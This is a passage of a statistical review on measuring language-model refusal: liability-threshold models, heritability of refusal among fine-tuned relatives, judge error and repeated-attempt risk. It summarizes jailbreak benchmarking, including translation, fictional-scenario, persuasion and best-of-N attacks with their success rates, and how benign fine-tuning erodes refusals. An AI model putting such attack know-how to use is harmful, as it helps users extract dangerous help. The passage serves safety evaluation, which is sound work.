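Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that a single threshold suits abilities but not propensities, their term for tendencies such as caution. A person choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 gets the best average result from the second option. Someone too averse to risk takes the $10, while someone too fond of it takes the long shot. Success therefore requires a propensity between a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

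P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The constant A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. For narrow bands, the researchers adjust the slope so that the probability is close to 50% at each limit. If u goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the model reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model, which has only a lower threshold. If l goes to minus infinity, only the upper threshold remains.

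Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the model on twelve language models and four propensities other than refusal: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They used system prompts to induce seven levels of each propensity. For most combinations of language model and propensity, the intended and estimated levels had a correlation of at least 0.9. Adding propensities to measures of ability slightly improved predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks (AUROC rose by 0.019).

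Refusal needs only one threshold, because a higher liability makes refusal more likely on every request. Correct behavior has two sides, since a strict model wrongly refuses harmless requests and a lax one wrongly answers harmful ones, but only one of these errors is possible on each request. For example, if a harmful request has a threshold of −1, a harmless one has a threshold of 1, and both have a slope of 2, a model with θ = 0 handles each correctly 88% of the time. If θ rises to 3, the model almost always refuses the harmful request but answers the harmless one only 2% of the time. Without A and the adjustment to the slope, the two-sided formula is the probability of handling both correctly if the two answers are independent. The one-threshold model can therefore describe the same trade-off if researchers score whether the model refused and keep harmful and harmless requests separate.

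A two-sided model would be more useful for requests whose best answer lies between refusal and full compliance, such as a medical question that calls for general safety information but no doses. A strict AI model would refuse, and a lax one would give the doses. Like the model of mild and severe disease that Reich, James and Morris proposed, the two-sided model would have two thresholds on one liability, and the best answer would lie between them.

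In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released 8,376 questions built for the two-sided model, covering 28 propensities but again not refusal. They designed each question to use only one limit, so an AI model could fail it by having too much of the propensity or too little, but not both.

### Probabilities alongside yes-or-no answers

All of these studies reduced the answers to 0s and 1s, which discards information when researchers know how likely a model was to give each answer. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit the two-parameter model to both kinds of data at once. Each observation y contributes

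y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

to the quantity that they maximize. If y is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary log-likelihood. If y is a probability such as 0.97, the same expression still gives valid estimates, provided that probabilities and yes-or-no answers have the same average for a given model and question.

In simulations, probabilities were more informative than yes-or-no answers. Adding 50 AI models with probability data to 100 with yes-or-no data improved the estimates of slopes and thresholds slightly more than adding another 100 with yes-or-no data. Adding yes-or-no data to a sample of probabilities initially made the estimates worse, because the method gives noisy data as much weight as precise data.

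Takayama and Shimizu applied the method to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, combining records from 6,544 model entries on two leaderboards. For the 22 models on both, the yes-or-no records tended to give higher ability estimates. One likely reason is that the yes-or-no leaderboard used a temperature of zero. At that setting, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% chooses it every time, so it scores 1 instead of 0.6.

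The same problem could arise with refusal if researchers sampled a base model's answers repeatedly but tested its fine-tunes at a temperature of zero. They could then mistake the difference in method for an effect of fine-tuning. Researchers could also use the log-odds that an answer opens with a refusal as the probability data, but only if the probability of such an opening matched the rate at which full answers were refusals.

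### Relatives as independent test-takers

Item response theory normally treats test-takers as independent draws from a population. This is reasonable for students who work separately, but many AI models are partly copied from other models. The 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study include 36 from Qwen and 19 from Mistral, as well as models from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Nous Research whose names show they are derived from Meta's Llama.

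The researchers' results suggest that models from the same developer are alike. Among 8,911 pairs of models, a 40-request test could not separate the two models in 41 pairs on any benchmark. In 24 of those 41 pairs (59%), both models came from the same developer, compared with about 7% of all possible pairs among the 192 models. Shared ancestry or similar safety training could explain this. The models in these 41 pairs still got different results on a median of 1,052 requests, so models with nearly equal liabilities can differ in which requests they refuse.

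Relatives add less information than their number suggests. If n models all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they tell us as much about the population average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated models. With a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example of siblings, 36 fine-tunes of one base model would count as only 1.6 independent models. The language study is an extreme case because its 61 configurations are only 16 models, most of them run at four settings of how randomly they choose words. Settings of the same model had almost identical values of θ. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with one configuration per model and got much the same results, with English the least safe language for 6 of the 16. That removed the duplicates, but the 16 models still came from only five developers.

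Relatedness can distort the estimates as well as make them look too precise. If most Qwen models refuse a request and most Mistral models answer it, the request will have a steep slope even if responses to it depend only on the model's family. Correlations between benchmarks could likewise come mainly from a few differences between families. Takayama and Shimizu found such a family pattern on MMLU's questions about government and politics. Models with the same estimated ability had different average probabilities of answering correctly, and one band of higher averages consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. They acknowledge that related models can violate the independence that their standard errors assume.

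A direct remedy is to add an effect for the base model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the equal-slope version of item response theory is already a mixed model with random effects for test-takers and questions. Adding the base-model effect would turn it into the refusal equation with logistic noise.

Researchers can also check how much their predictions depend on related models by leaving out a whole family. When Zhang and colleagues left out random answers, their model predicted them with an AUROC of 0.939, better than any simpler method they tried. When they left out one developer's models at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.834, below the 0.863 they got by using the other models' average for the same request and language.

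## Controlled families of models and repeated fine-tuning

To find out whether related models inherit their resemblance or owe it to similar treatment by developers, researchers have to train the relatives themselves.

### Twins and siblings among 150 models

Chang and colleagues did this in their twin study, starting from DataDecide, a public collection of base models that covers 25 data recipes. A recipe is a set of training texts plus rules for filtering and mixing them. For each recipe, DataDecide has three models of about a billion parameters, each pretrained with a different random seed. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the texts.

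The researchers gave all 75 base models the same post-training, including the same safety data. They ran it twice on each base model, with the examples in a different random order each time, which produced 150 derived models. Two models derived from the same base model are twins in this design.

Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a judge labeled each answer as a refusal or not. This gave each model a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, and the researchers correlated the profiles of every pair of models. Because 20 answers measure a rate only roughly, even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. The researchers estimated this noise by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones, then corrected for it. For twins in the main data recipe, the correction raised the correlation from 0.930 to 0.985.

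| What the two models share | Average correlation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 0.779 | |
| Post-training and data recipe | 0.811 | 0.032 |
| Post-training, data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.173 |

The correlations came in this order in all 25 recipes. Most of the agreement is common to all the models, since they all tend to refuse blatant requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. This shared part is q, the effect of the request, in the refusal equation. The remaining 0.221 is roughly the share of w, the interaction between model and request. By a rough calculation for this reference, 78% of that share is associated with the pretraining run, 14% with the data recipe and 7% with the post-training seed. Derived models can therefore inherit a base model's weaknesses to particular jailbreaks as well as its general tendency to refuse.

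A further check supports this reading. In 1,212 of the prompts, one of 91 jailbreak templates surrounds one of 300 harmful requests. Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, and subtracted both. The remainder correlated at 0.946 between twins but at 0.421 between models that shared only a recipe.

The profiles are distinctive enough to identify a model's parent. Given one twin's profile, the researchers picked the other twin out of 75 candidates every time. With only 50 random prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time. The same method identified the right data recipe for only 24 of 50 models.

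### The trained parameters, not the seed

Twins share a pretraining seed as well as a base model, so the seed might explain their resemblance. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with the same starting parameters and the same texts in the same order.

The reruns still diverged because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so tiny rounding differences appeared at the first training step and grew. By the end, the distance between the first rerun's parameters and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original's and those of a run with a different seed. Models derived from the original and the two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 across base models, much closer to the 0.814 for ordinary runs of that recipe than to the 0.985 for twins.

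Sharing only the initial parameters, or only the order of the texts, made no detectable difference. Twins are alike because they start from the same trained parameters. A researcher studying a base model's descendants therefore can't replace a lost base model by repeating its training, even with the original seed and data.

### How often the models refuse

Correlations between profiles show whether two models fail on the same prompts, but not whether they fail equally often. If one model's non-refusal rates were all exactly 10 percentage points higher than another's, the correlation would still be 1. These correlations therefore mainly reflect q and w. We have to compare the models' average rates to learn about b and f, the effects of the base model and of fine-tuning on the general tendency to refuse.

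Chang and colleagues corrected for the judge's tendency to label refusals as answers, then divided the variance of these averages into three parts. The data recipe accounted for 49% (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). So the data recipe has little effect on which jailbreaks succeed but may have a large effect on how many succeed.

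This second result resembles a heritability. A derived model inherits the effects of both the recipe and the run through its base model's parameters, so the inherited share is 49% + 32% = 81%. This is a per-model heritability on the observed scale, because the researchers calculated it from percentages. The Dempster-Lerner formula doesn't apply, because each average covers about 64,000 answers and so contains almost no noise from single outcomes.

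The split between recipe and run depends heavily on the prompts and the judge. These are the shares before correction for judge error, with the last column added for this reference:

| Prompts and judge | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed | Inherited in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, main judge | 51% | 31% | 18% | 82% |
| Jailbreaks, second judge | 23% | 49% | 28% | 72% |
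| Plain harmful requests, main judge | 62% | 29% | 9% | 91% |
| Harmless requests, main judge | 12% | 72% | 16% | 84% |

The inherited total is much steadier than its two parts. But with only 25 recipes, all these estimates are imprecise, and on jailbreaks the intervals for the recipe and the run overlap widely.

The total is also high partly because every model had the same post-training except for the order of the examples, and a uniform environment raises heritability. For base models from three of the recipes, Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety data with an equal amount from other public sources. Average non-refusal on jailbreaks fell from 49% to 25% in the main recipe and by 14 to 16 points in the other two, whereas the standard deviation due to the pretraining run was 2.7 points.

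Suppose half of the 150 models had received the second set of safety data and it lowered their rates by 18 points, the average of the three drops. The inherited share would then be about 19% instead of 82%, even if every base model had the same effect as before. The 81% still holds, but only for models with the same post-training.

The safety data also changed which prompts worked. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, well below the 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. Sharing a run still raised the correlation, which was only 0.470 for models that differed in both.

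### A rough analysis on the liability scale

Chang and colleagues repeated their analysis with other judges, other kinds of prompts and smaller models, but always used percentages rather than probits or log-odds. Using percentages probably matters little for the overall variance shares, because the models' average non-refusal rates, after correction for judge error, range from 21% to 36%, where the probit curve is fairly straight.

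The scale matters more for individual prompts. In the main recipe, the average model refused 12% of the jailbreak prompts all 20 times and never refused another 8.5%, so about a fifth of its rates have no finite probit. The scale also matters when comparing models of different sizes. The twins' correlation was higher than that of same-recipe pairs by 0.20 in models with 150 million parameters and by 0.17 in models with a billion. But the smaller models answered 78% of the jailbreak prompts, which left less room for their refusal rates to vary and so lowered the correlation between same-recipe pairs. Part of the larger gap may therefore come from the scale.

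The published figures are detailed enough for a rough liability-scale estimate, which was calculated for this reference. A prompt is a reliable failure for a model if the model answers it at least nine times in ten. About 21.6% of prompts are reliable failures for a given model. When a prompt is a reliable failure for the first model of a pair, it is also a reliable failure for the second 75.0% of the time for twins, 60.9% for models with the same recipe and 58.7% for models with different recipes. Falconer's method requires the incidence in a population, which is the 21.6%, and the incidence in relatives, which is the percentage for each kind of pair.

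Falconer's original formula gives twins an impossible correlation in liability of 1.08. Edwards noticed the same error in 1960s twin data, and it appears here because more than half of the twins are "affected." The tetrachoric correlation avoids this error.

We can also use the study's figures to run a version of Reich, James and Morris's test with two thresholds. Some prompts are at opposite extremes for a pair of models, meaning that one model answers at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%. If the two liabilities are jointly normal, we can predict how common such prompts should be.

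| Pair | Correlation in liability | Opposite extremes, predicted | Opposite extremes, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | 0.89 | 0.0014% | 0.0004% |
| Same recipe | 0.74 | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Different recipes | 0.71 | 0.31% | 0.39% |

The correlations are lower than the published ones mainly because they include the noise from using only 20 answers. They otherwise agree with the published ones, with the pretraining run adding about five times as much as the recipe. Subtracting the correlation for different recipes from the twins' correlation leaves 0.18, so roughly 18% of the variance in liability is associated with sharing a base model.

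For twins, the predicted number of cases is about three among 240,825 combinations of pair and prompt, and the researchers found one. For models with the same recipe, the predicted and observed shares agree closely. For models with different recipes, opposite extremes are about a quarter more common than predicted, perhaps partly because models from one unusual data recipe agree poorly with all the others. On this rough test, a joint normal distribution describes the liabilities of related models fairly well.

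A proper analysis could use the judge's labels for every prompt and model, which Chang and colleagues have released. The 150 models gave about 9.6 million answers to the jailbreak prompts. A probit mixed model could include random effects for the recipe, the run, the derived model and the prompt, and for the interaction of the prompt with each of the other three. Because every model answered every prompt 20 times, the analysis could distinguish w from sampling noise. It would also have to account for the judge's errors.

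### Repeating a fine-tune with a new seed

The derived models in the twin study came from a large post-training program that included safety data. Most people who fine-tune a model use a small dataset of their own, often with no safety examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how repeatable the effects of such fine-tuning are.

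Researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on two general-purpose datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety-related questions. They repeated each fine-tune with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. The harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for both models and both datasets.

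The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the Llama model's score after four passes through Dolly ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, a difference of 0.3 probits. The same shift in liability would raise the rate of a model that fulfilled only 2% of harmful requests to about 4%, or to 3.3% if the shift were measured in log-odds. A difference between seeds of 9 percentage points in a weak model might therefore be only 1 or 2 points in a safe one.

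We can't attribute the whole 9-point gap between the highest and lowest scores to the seed, because the models' responses in this comparison were also sampled partly at random. If all five models had been equally harmful, that randomness alone would typically have produced a gap of up to 4.6 points. The observed gap is about twice that, but it is also the largest of many that the researchers could have reported. At a temperature of zero, the scores still differed between seeds.

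For comparison, the post-training seed in the twin study had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which implies a typical gap of about 5 points between the highest and lowest of five models. Both studies suggest that one fine-tune is too few to judge a fine-tuning recipe. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem with base models. When they compared two data recipes using one model from each, the ranking was the reverse of the one based on six-model averages 23% of the time.

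Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the training procedure itself causes the loss of refusals. They had the Llama model write its own answers to the questions in both datasets, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers, and it fell after one pass through the Dolly questions. In the refusal equation, f therefore depends strongly on how much the new text differs from what the model would have written, not just on the amount of training.

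### The same data in nine languages

The refusal equation assumes that f is independent of b, so that a fine-tuning recipe has the same average effect on every base model. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that can test this assumption in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generate 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translate them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language version with three seeds. Including variations in the length and strength of training, the study covers 357 models.

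The effect depended on the base model and the language. Hawkins and colleagues give detailed results for the smallest model in each family, using the same 440 unsafe requests as Fraser and colleagues. In the table, compliance is the share of the English versions of these requests that the model fulfilled, averaged over the three seeds.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
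|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Fine-tuning on the Hindi examples raised compliance most in Gemma and Llama but lowered it most in Qwen. Changing the scale can't reverse the direction of an effect, so the effects of base model and recipe aren't additive, even in probits. Qwen's drop in compliance may not reflect greater caution, because fine-tuning also made the model comply with fewer harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general quality deteriorated.

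The researchers also gave each model the unsafe requests in the language it was fine-tuned on. This allows a parallel-shift test of fine-tuning itself, using English and the other language instead of easy and hard requests. The probits below were calculated for this reference, and a positive number means the model became more compliant.

| Model and fine-tuning language | Compliance with requests in that language | Shift in that language | Shift in English |
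|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Portuguese | 17.7% → 60.3% | +1.19 | +1.10 |
| Llama, Portuguese | 13.2% → 25.8% | +0.47 | +0.39 |
| Qwen, Portuguese | 65.7% → 43.0% | −0.58 | −0.36 |
| Gemma, Hindi | 16.6% → 42.0% | +0.77 | +1.25 |
| Llama, Hindi | 23.0% → 13.7% | −0.36 | +0.41 |
| Qwen, Hindi | 42.3% → 4.8% | −1.47 | −1.31 |

The difference between two shifts in the same row has a standard error of roughly 0.13 to 0.15, so four of the six rows are consistent with a parallel shift. In the Gemma model fine-tuned on Hindi, compliance rose much more for English requests than for Hindi ones. In the Llama model fine-tuned on Hindi, compliance rose for English requests and fell for Hindi ones, which a single liability for all languages can't describe. A test in English would miss that model's increased refusal in Hindi.

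A model's family also didn't predict its response to fine-tuning very well. Fine-tuning on English examples more than doubled the smaller Gemma model's compliance but barely changed that of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Al Hasan and Biswas's audit found signs that refusal rates are more stable within the Llama and Qwen families than between them, but only for developers' own releases. Similar refusal rates at release don't guarantee similar rates after a third party fine-tunes the models.

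Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. This distance could serve as the length of a fine-tuning branch in a tree of models, but a longer branch by this measure doesn't mean a larger expected change in refusal. In five of the six models, fine-tuning on English examples moved the direction the most, yet it often left compliance closest to where it started. In both Llama models, the smallest movements came with the largest increases in compliance.

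### Fine-tuning for a task

The researchers in both of these studies chose the training settings themselves. Developers usually try several settings and keep the model that does best on the task they care about. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers and, for each task, selected the version with the highest accuracy. They then gave it 1,840 unsafe requests. The table shows the share of responses that a judge labeled harmful.

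| Fine-tuning task | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| Math problems | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Qwen-4B was by far the most harmful model before fine-tuning, but training on math problems nearly erased the difference. Its harmfulness fell by 0.76 of a probit, while the other three models changed by 0.15 or less. After training on science questions with reasoning, it was still the most harmful, but by a smaller margin. So a derived model can lose much of what made its parent unusual. The refusal equation doesn't allow for this, because in it b passes on unchanged. The evidence is limited because it depends on one model and the judge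 measured harmfulness rather than refusal.

The results for multiple-choice science are misleading because the training taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter, and they often did so even when the request was harmful. The judge labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Qwen-4B's unsafe rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, or more than half a probit, but most of that rise doesn't reflect a greater willingness to help with harmful requests.

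No transformation can fix this problem, because a stray letter is neither a refusal nor compliance. Researchers need to remove such answers or count them separately before estimating liability. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity here measures how improbable a model's text is under another language model, and high values can reveal incoherent answers.

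The direction of change could also depend on the benchmark and the outcome measured. After training on math problems, Llama-8B was clearly less harmful than its parent on one set of unsafe requests but more harmful on another. If fine-tuning had only shifted a single liability, both rates would have moved in the same direction. As Llama-1B trained longer on the Alpaca data, the share of its responses labeled harmful fell, while the share that fulfilled the request rose overall.

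### Ten generations

All of these experiments follow a lineage for one generation of fine-tuning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* follows chains of owl-preferring models for ten generations, over which the share of answers expressing the preference fell from 100% to 21%.

The models also never expressed the preference without the default system prompt, although a probe of their activations still gave a positive reading. We would expect this from a threshold trait. A lineage can keep passing on a liability too low to have any visible effect, and a change in circumstances, such as a different system prompt, can bring the trait back above the threshold.

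Alternatively, the probe could be detecting something related to owls that doesn't influence the models' choices. We also can't calculate how much liability the lineage lost, because the starting value of 100% has no finite probit.

More importantly, the trait was a preference for an animal rather than refusal. Developers train models extensively to refuse harmful requests, whereas these models acquired their preference from one round of fine-tuning, so refusal may fade at a very different rate. A similar experiment on refusal would test every generation with several system prompts, including some that make refusal more likely. For example, two generations might both refuse 0% of one type of request under the default prompt but 10% and 40% under a stricter one. Researchers could then measure a difference in liability that they couldn't detect under the default prompt.

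## Judge error, repeated attempts and rates near zero

Converting a percentage to a probit carries over any error in the percentage and magnifies it near 0% or 100%. An error of 0.1 percentage points changes the probit about 15 times as much at 1% as at 50%. So before comparing two models' liabilities, we need to know what each percentage measures and how accurate it is.

### What an attack success rate counts

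Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

One of their examples is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. Huang and colleagues tried their method 392 times on each request and counted the request as a success if any attempt worked, but they tried the established method only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which method works better.

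Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods with a baseline of unmodified requests. They allowed the jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request and the baseline one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts on a Llama 2 model, it succeeded on 83% of requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

Some of the requests were also not clearly harmful, so a model that answered them isn't necessarily unsafe. Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

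*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) measured how much these choices matter. It tested eight attacks on three models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second used a trained classifier, and the third used a language model with written criteria for how specific and convincing an answer was.

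| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful attack according to two judges and the least successful according to the third. The success rates of 96.0% and 2.7% differ by 3.7 probits, even though the attack, models and requests were the same. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal phrase, but they didn't help with the request.

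The number and arrangement of attempts also affected the results. On one model, a rewriting attack initially scored 64% and the fictional scenario 32%. After the researchers changed how many attempts each attack had and how the rewriting attack organized them, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the fictional scenario 66%.

### How judge errors create a false floor

Even when two percentages count the same thing, the judge makes mistakes. Its errors affect the measured rate as follows:

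measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

The hit rate here is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first model, and 90% and 30% from the second. The models would appear to differ by 0.35 probits even though only the judge's errors differ. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed this problem with their judge, which often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. Fine-tuning can change how a model declines requests, so a judge may also make different errors on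 a parent and its derived models.

When harmful answers are rare, most flagged answers may be false positives. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 2% of harmless ones. The probits below are for the share of requests that did not get a harmful answer.

| True harmful compliance | Measured | True probit | Measured probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | infinite | 2.05 |
| 0.1% | 2.10% | 3.09 | 2.03 |
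| 1% | 2.98% | 2.33 | 1.88 |
| 10% | 11.80% | 1.28 | 1.19 |

The measured rate cannot fall below 2%, however safe the model is. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests does so ten times as often as one that complies with 0.1%, but its measured rate is only 1.4 times as high. The difference between the two rates shrinks from 0.76 probits to 0.15. In a test with 1,000 answers from each model, the judge would flag about 30 from the first and 21 from the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

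In principle, we can undo the error by subtracting 2% from the measured rate and dividing by 98%. But this requires a very accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. If that rate were really 1.5%, a true rate of 0.1% would come out as −0.4%. To estimate a false-positive rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.1 points, people would have to check nearly 20,000 harmless answers. Reading the 20 or 30 flagged answers in every thousand is much less work. It removes the false positives, but doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge missed.

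In the 150-model twin study, the average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts was 52.8% according to the judge. Chang and colleagues checked the judge against 400 responses they labeled by hand. The judge identified 97.7% of the real non-refusals, but only 52.8% of the responses it labeled as non-refusals were correct (the match with the average rate is a coincidence). Multiplying the measured rate by the share of correct non-refusal labels, separately for two sources of prompts, lowered the average to 27.8% (interval 23.0% to 32.4%), a drop of 0.66 probits.

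The hand labels imply that the judge flagged about 37% of the responses it should have left unflagged. With that false-positive rate, a model that refused every jailbreak prompt would still have a measured non-refusal rate of about 37%. Multiplying the measured rates by the share of flags that were correct doesn't remove this floor, because it shrinks every model's rate by roughly the same proportion. After this correction, the models' rates range from 21% to 36%, a width of 0.45 probits. If the false-positive rate was the same for every model, the formula above would put the rates between roughly 5% and 53%, a width of about 1.7 probits.

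We can't determine which correction is better from the hand labels, because they include only about 16 responses per data recipe. The choice hardly affects the study's estimate that models inherit 81% of the variance in their average rates, since either correction multiplies all differences between models by nearly the same factor. But the choice could matter a great deal for a heritability calculated from probits.

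People also disagree about what counts as a refusal. In 28 cases, one of the two annotators called a response a refusal and the other called it harmless compliance. The same annotator chose refusal in 27 of them.

At low rates, missed harmful answers can matter more than false positives. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used two judges to score the same answers from small open-weight models. One flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%, a difference of one probit. In a human audit of one model's answers, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Of the answers that both judges had passed, people considered about 3% harmful (interval 1% to 9%). Because the judges passed the great majority of answers, the harmful ones they missed, which an audit of only flagged answers would not find, could outnumber the ones they caught.

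### When a model never fails

If none of a model's answers is harmful, its measured rate is 0% and has no finite probit. A common remedy is the log-linear correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe in their guide to signal detection. It adds 0.5 to the number of failures, k, and 1 to the number of answers, n:

corrected rate = (k + 0.5)/(n + 1)

When k is 0, the result is a convention for getting a finite number. It depends only on n, the size of the test, and provides no further information about how safe the model is.

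An upper bound on the failure rate is more informative. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it gives n answers without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Higher failure rates make a perfect record less likely, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound. For the 187 relatives without club-foot in Falconer's data, this bound is 1.6%, slightly below the 1.96% that he allowed.

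| Answers, none harmful | Corrected rate | Corrected probit | Upper bound on rate | Lower bound on probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.495% | 2.58 | 2.95% | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 3.29 | 0.30% | 2.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 0.03% | 3.43 |

Suppose a researcher tests a parent model with 1,000 requests and its fine-tune with 100, and neither model fails. After the log-linear correction, the fine-tune appears to have lost 0.7 probits, but this difference comes entirely from its smaller test.

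The bound also assumes that the answers are independent. If 1,000 answers consist of 20 answers to each of 50 requests, the researcher has sampled only 50 requests. The model could still fail every time on up to about 6% of requests of that kind.

Leaving out requests that never drew a harmful answer would make models look less safe than they are. For one Llama model, a simpler analysis that dropped requests with fewer than three successes would have roughly doubled the estimated typical success rate, from about 6% to 13%. Biroli instead treats a request with no harmful answers as evidence that its risk is below some level. The probit mixed model described earlier avoids the problem in a similar way, because it uses the counts themselves and never has to calculate the probit of 0%.

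### Risk over repeated attempts

A user whose request the model refuses can simply ask again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A risk of 1% per attempt becomes 60% after 90 attempts. In the refusal equation, only the sampling noise, e, changes between attempts.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a test in which a Llama 2 model received 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Three judges scored the answers: keyword matching, a classifier and a language model. When the model answered each request once, none of the judges recorded a success. After 100 answers to each request, keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of them and the language model for 50%. The researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%.

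Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. The same paper calculates that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would record at least one false success for 39.5% of requests in 50 attempts each, even if the model never failed.

We can't predict the risk over many attempts from the average risk per attempt alone, because requests differ. Some succeed early and others hardly ever do, so the overall rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each request its own success probability and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes in n attempts then has a beta-binomial distribution, and the paper fits α and β to the observed counts.

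Under this model, the share of requests that have resisted every attempt shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) once N is large. If researchers have measured the success rate after n attempts, they can estimate it after N:

rate after N = 1 − (1 − rate after n) × (n/N)^α

For example, suppose that 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Ten times as many attempts would reduce the share of requests that haven't succeeded from 40% to about 16%, so the success rate after 1,000 attempts would be about 84%.

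Feng and colleagues tested the beta method on 159 HarmBench requests with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which plugs each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, had an average error of 12.04 points. It wrongly assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. In one case, the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the beta method predicted 89.4%, while the true rate was 92.6%.

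The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts, which a comparison of single answers would have missed.

### How risk varies between requests

The risk after thousands of attempts depends mainly on the requests that the model refuses most reliably, which lie in the far tail of the liability distribution. Data on repeated attempts can therefore test whether liability is normally distributed in that tail, where single answers provide almost no information.

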